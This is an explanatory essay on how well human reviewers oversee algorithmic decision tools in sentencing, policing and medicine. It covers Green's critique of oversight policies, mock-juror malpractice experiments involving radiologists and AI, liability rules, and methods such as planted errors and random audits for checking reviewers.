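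Regulators then need a way to tell whether a reviewer really made a decision or just approved the software's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign. But if a tool is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides it only 20 times. A reviewer who overrides it 150 times looks more independent, but at least 130 of those overrides are wrong. As with the Durham police, the regulator needs to know what the reviewer does when the tool is wrong.

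### A risk score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. It also required each score to come with a written list of concerns about the tool.

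The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, which it can't do if judges may use it only for decisions they would have made anyway.

A partial answer to Green is that upholding Loomis's sentence doesn't mean scores may never matter, since a score could make no difference in his case and still properly tip the balance in a closer one. But the ruling does little to help judges tell when they have given a score too much weight. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight than other considerations, and people often don't notice such changes in themselves. The written concerns may not fix this, since general warnings in experiments reduced over-reliance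 somewhat but didn't identify which advice was wrong.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | What they ask for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes part, or people affected get protections such as a later human review | A token human role can be enough to avoid the rule |
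| Preserve human discretion | 14 | The person may depart from the advice | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The person can disagree, understands the tool and weighs other evidence | The term has no precise definition, and explanations and training don't reliably help |

Green chose documents partly because they concerned controversial American tools, so they aren't a representative sample of the world's laws. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion come from courts, agencies and companies involved with those tools, and some of these organizations had a reason to reassure the public.

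Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches asks. The evidence includes studies of judges and experiments in which people misjudged when to override AI advice. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police judged the software's matches correct about three times as often as they were. But Green also cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its errors. More recently, a judge in Dane County was better at avoiding unnecessary bail than the tool used there would have been.

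These exceptions show that human review can work, but a government can't assume that its own reviewers will be exceptions too. Green's demand that agencies test their reviewers first is therefore easier to defend than the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

Green also argues that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more objective than its staff, then respond to criticism of the algorithm's mistakes by saying that staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service did something similar. It promoted the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as precise, but also described it as only a "second opinion".

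Oversight can also move blame down the hierarchy. After the Williams arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The detectives did investigate badly, but senior officials had chosen to use the software, which the chief had acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that those officials and the companies that supplied the software bear more of the responsibility.

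Green would object to some tools even if human review improved. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance as well as to false matches, and a reviewer who removed every false match would make the surveillance more effective. This argument depends on whether the surveillance is unjust, which experiments on reviewers can't determine.

### Putting the burden on the institution

Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", has two stages before an agency can use an algorithm. The agency must justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it is suitable and that the planned human review works. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan.

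The first stage includes deciding how much of the work people should do. If a decision needs a lot of individual judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would leave it to people. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm should do most of the work, because human involvement could make the results worse. In other cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

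Green wants agencies to test an algorithm on members of the public, then on the professionals who will use it, and to keep monitoring it. The second test matters because professionals can behave differently from the public. Dutch civil servants, for example, showed no sign of following advice selectively based on ethnicity. For the public stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

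This would stop an agency from relying on human review it had never tested. It would also delay useful tools while people kept making avoidable mistakes. A council might also approve a popular but inaccurate tool. Public approval makes officials answerable for the choice, but the evidence from the first stage has to show whether the tool works.

### Four conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but cites studies in which people caught errors and designs that seem to help. In one design, the AI produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

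They propose that an overseer is effective if, and only if, four conditions hold. The examples of failure come mostly from the EDPS.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | An advisory group couldn't change how Britain's exams regulator used its 2020 grading algorithm |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and what to do about it | Judges in Spain's Basque Country lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence score |
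| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | A person watching a fleet of self-driving cars gets so bored that their mind wanders (Sterz and colleagues' hypothetical) |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | Australian welfare staff approved automated debt notices without proper review, under pressure to process large numbers |

A reviewer's formal power to override an algorithm may mean little in practice. Advisers in Poland's employment offices were allowed to change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but they had heavy workloads and too little training. Some local managers discouraged or even banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

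It is also difficult to ensure by law that reviewers have the right intentions. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank could give such employees time, training and a working override button, and their reviews could still fall short of what anti-discrimination law requires.

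The four conditions are useful for finding out why a review failed, but less useful for predicting whether one will succeed, because one of them, epistemic access, includes much of what researchers are trying to establish. A reviewer who knows that a particular recommendation is dangerous, and what to do about it, has already solved the hardest problem. Green's objection is largely that reviewers don't have this knowledge. Sterz and colleagues' answer therefore works only where an organisation can supply it, for example by training reviewers on a tool's particular errors or giving them evidence that the tool doesn't use.

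### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, but organisations sometimes blame people who don't meet them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A human operator can likewise protect the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure.

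An operator with limited control can still be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators criticised both the driver and Uber, which had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. The driver could have put her phone away, but punishing only her would have left Uber free to give the same job to another bored driver.

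The EDPS recommends that investigators look beyond the last person who could have intervened. If a controller misses a warning in an automated safety system, investigators should ask why so many warnings went unmanaged and whether the procedures gave the controller enough guidance. Such an investigation could still find that the controller was careless, but it would also find causes that would affect a new controller.

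### What mock jurors punish

Fear of blame can change reviewers' decisions. Albright attributed Kentucky judges' leniency to the fact that a recommendation gave them some protection from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A doctor who disagrees with an AI can be more exposed to blame, because the AI's output can become evidence in a malpractice case.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought this risk to wider attention in November 2026. The article's figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in May 2025. According to AZmed, a radiology software company, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error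 rate. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (2 Minute Medicine).

For the brain bleed, the share who decided against the radiologist depended heavily on the AI:

| What participants read | Decided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
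| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The figure for the case without AI comes from Medicine@Brown (2025). In the lung cancer case, 63.5% decided against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the cancer, and 78.7% did so when the AI had flagged it.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants may have reasoned that a flag gave the radiologist more reason to look again, which is reasonable if the AI is usually right. But if half of its flags are false alarms, many dismissals are correct, and participants who learned of this error rate were much more forgiving. A hospital that measures its AI's false alarms may therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

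These results give radiologists a reason to follow flags even when they are confident that nothing is wrong. Suppose a radiologist wants to dismiss 100 flags, of which 98 are false alarms and two are cancers. Dismissing them all would risk two lawsuits that the radiologist would probably lose. Ordering more tests for all 100 patients would catch both cancers but subject 98 patients to needless tests. That may be the right choice if the tests are safe and cheap. But the radiologist bears the legal risk while patients bear most of the burden of testing, so the radiologist may order the tests even when they do more harm than good.

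Liability gives radiologists a reason to investigate whenever they or the AI suspect a problem, rather than simply agree with the AI. If the AI finds nothing but the radiologist sees something suspicious, ordering a test carries little risk of a lawsuit over a missed disease. This incentive would reduce omission errors and increase false alarms. The experiment had no case in which a radiologist followed a false alarm and the patient came to harm, so it can't show whether jurors would punish that too.

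Its participants also didn't sit through a trial. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which might make the AI's finding more or less influential. Still, doctors can become more cautious without knowing their exact odds of losing, and lawyers may use even rough figures when deciding whether to settle.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave nearly 300 mock jurors another case of a missed brain bleed, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. They varied how the radiologist had worked. Penn State reports that nearly 75% decided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with an AI that had flagged the bleed, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

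The second radiologist had used a form of judgment-first review and still missed the bleed. The jurors were rewarding a more careful process, although experiments have had mixed results on whether that process makes decisions more accurate. A hospital might adopt it for legal protection and get slower readings that are no more accurate. The hospital could check whether the second reading ever changes a diagnosis, and whether those changes are right.

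### Changing who pays for mistakes

Overriding an AI can take more work than agreeing with it, even if no lawsuit follows. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a patient's thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's rating could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means reassuring the patient, documenting the reasons for not doing a biopsy, and taking on the legal risk if the AI turns out to be right.

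In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, as Bettelheim reports. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. But Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up experiment, told AJMC (2026) that software companies will probably be in a better position to protect themselves from liability.

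A liability shield that covered doctors who followed wrong AI advice, but not those who overrode right advice, would make overriding even riskier by comparison. If it covered both, doctors would be freer to use their own judgment but would have less legal reason to check the advice. Making vendors pay for errors in their products would give them a reason to fix those errors, which no individual doctor can do. But courts would then have to separate a product's faults from a doctor's misuse of it, which is difficult when the product and the doctor both contributed to the same decision.

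### Checking the reviewers

Organisation-level checks can measure how well the whole review process works. Airports already use one for staff who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments, and staff learn immediately whether they spotted them.

A hospital could do something similar by planting wrong AI ratings and revealing each one before it affected a patient. If a doctor corrected 60 out of 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate the doctor's catch rate (*c* in the accuracy formula) at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. To use the formula, it would also need the doctor's rate of wrong overrides (*w*).

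Researchers have tested this way of measuring reviewers in experiments, such as the one with mammograms and an invented AI. The EDPS bases its argument for using it in routine AI oversight on airport practice. The catch rate could also be misleading. If a tool makes 100 errors in 5,000 cases, adding 100 more doubles the error rate, which may make doctors look more carefully. Patients would benefit while the check continued, but the hospital couldn't assume the same catch rate after it stopped.

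Monitoring by hospitals and vendors can find errors that a doctor can't see in a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article in which the law professor W. Nicholson Price describes software that looked for pneumonia in X-rays. It worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. A doctor at another hospital could have caught some of the wrong readings but would have struggled to work out why they kept happening. Independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model also found a weakness that no single alert could have shown.

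Price thinks regulators rely too heavily on clinicians who have neither the time nor the expertise to check AI. In the short term, Price would give clinicians a few clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and support. In the long term, regulators would test medical AI for use with little clinical supervision, and experts would audit random samples of its output. Hospitals with few specialists would benefit most from software that needs little supervision, but many of them also lack the staff to monitor it, so someone else would have to audit it.

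The AI Act will require vendors to monitor high-risk products after selling them. According to Steptoe, the July amendments replaced a planned mandatory template for this monitoring with guidance, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for some tools. A breast cancer that a radiologist missed because of a low AI score may not appear until much later, and a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them to compare with the diagnosis.

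Random audits should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, since an error the reviewer also missed is unlikely to draw a complaint. But a small audit can easily miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose a hospital checks 200 cases at random, and 5% of its patients belong to a group for which the tool is wrong 10% of the time. The audit will include about ten of these patients and has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors among them. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure samples represent different groups.

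Some agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists these rules among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The rules probably discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, so their value depends on how accurate the tool is. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects half of the wrong advice and overrides 5% of the right advice. If the advice is 80% accurate, this reviewer's overrides add 60 right decisions per 1,000 cases, and a rule that halved all overrides would reduce the gain to 30. If the advice is 98% accurate, the overrides lead to 39 fewer right decisions per 1,000 cases, and the same rule would reduce the loss to about 20.

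A court or hospital could test such a rule by requiring reasons in a random half of cases and comparing the results. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer accepted the advice, so that accepting it does not always mean less paperwork.
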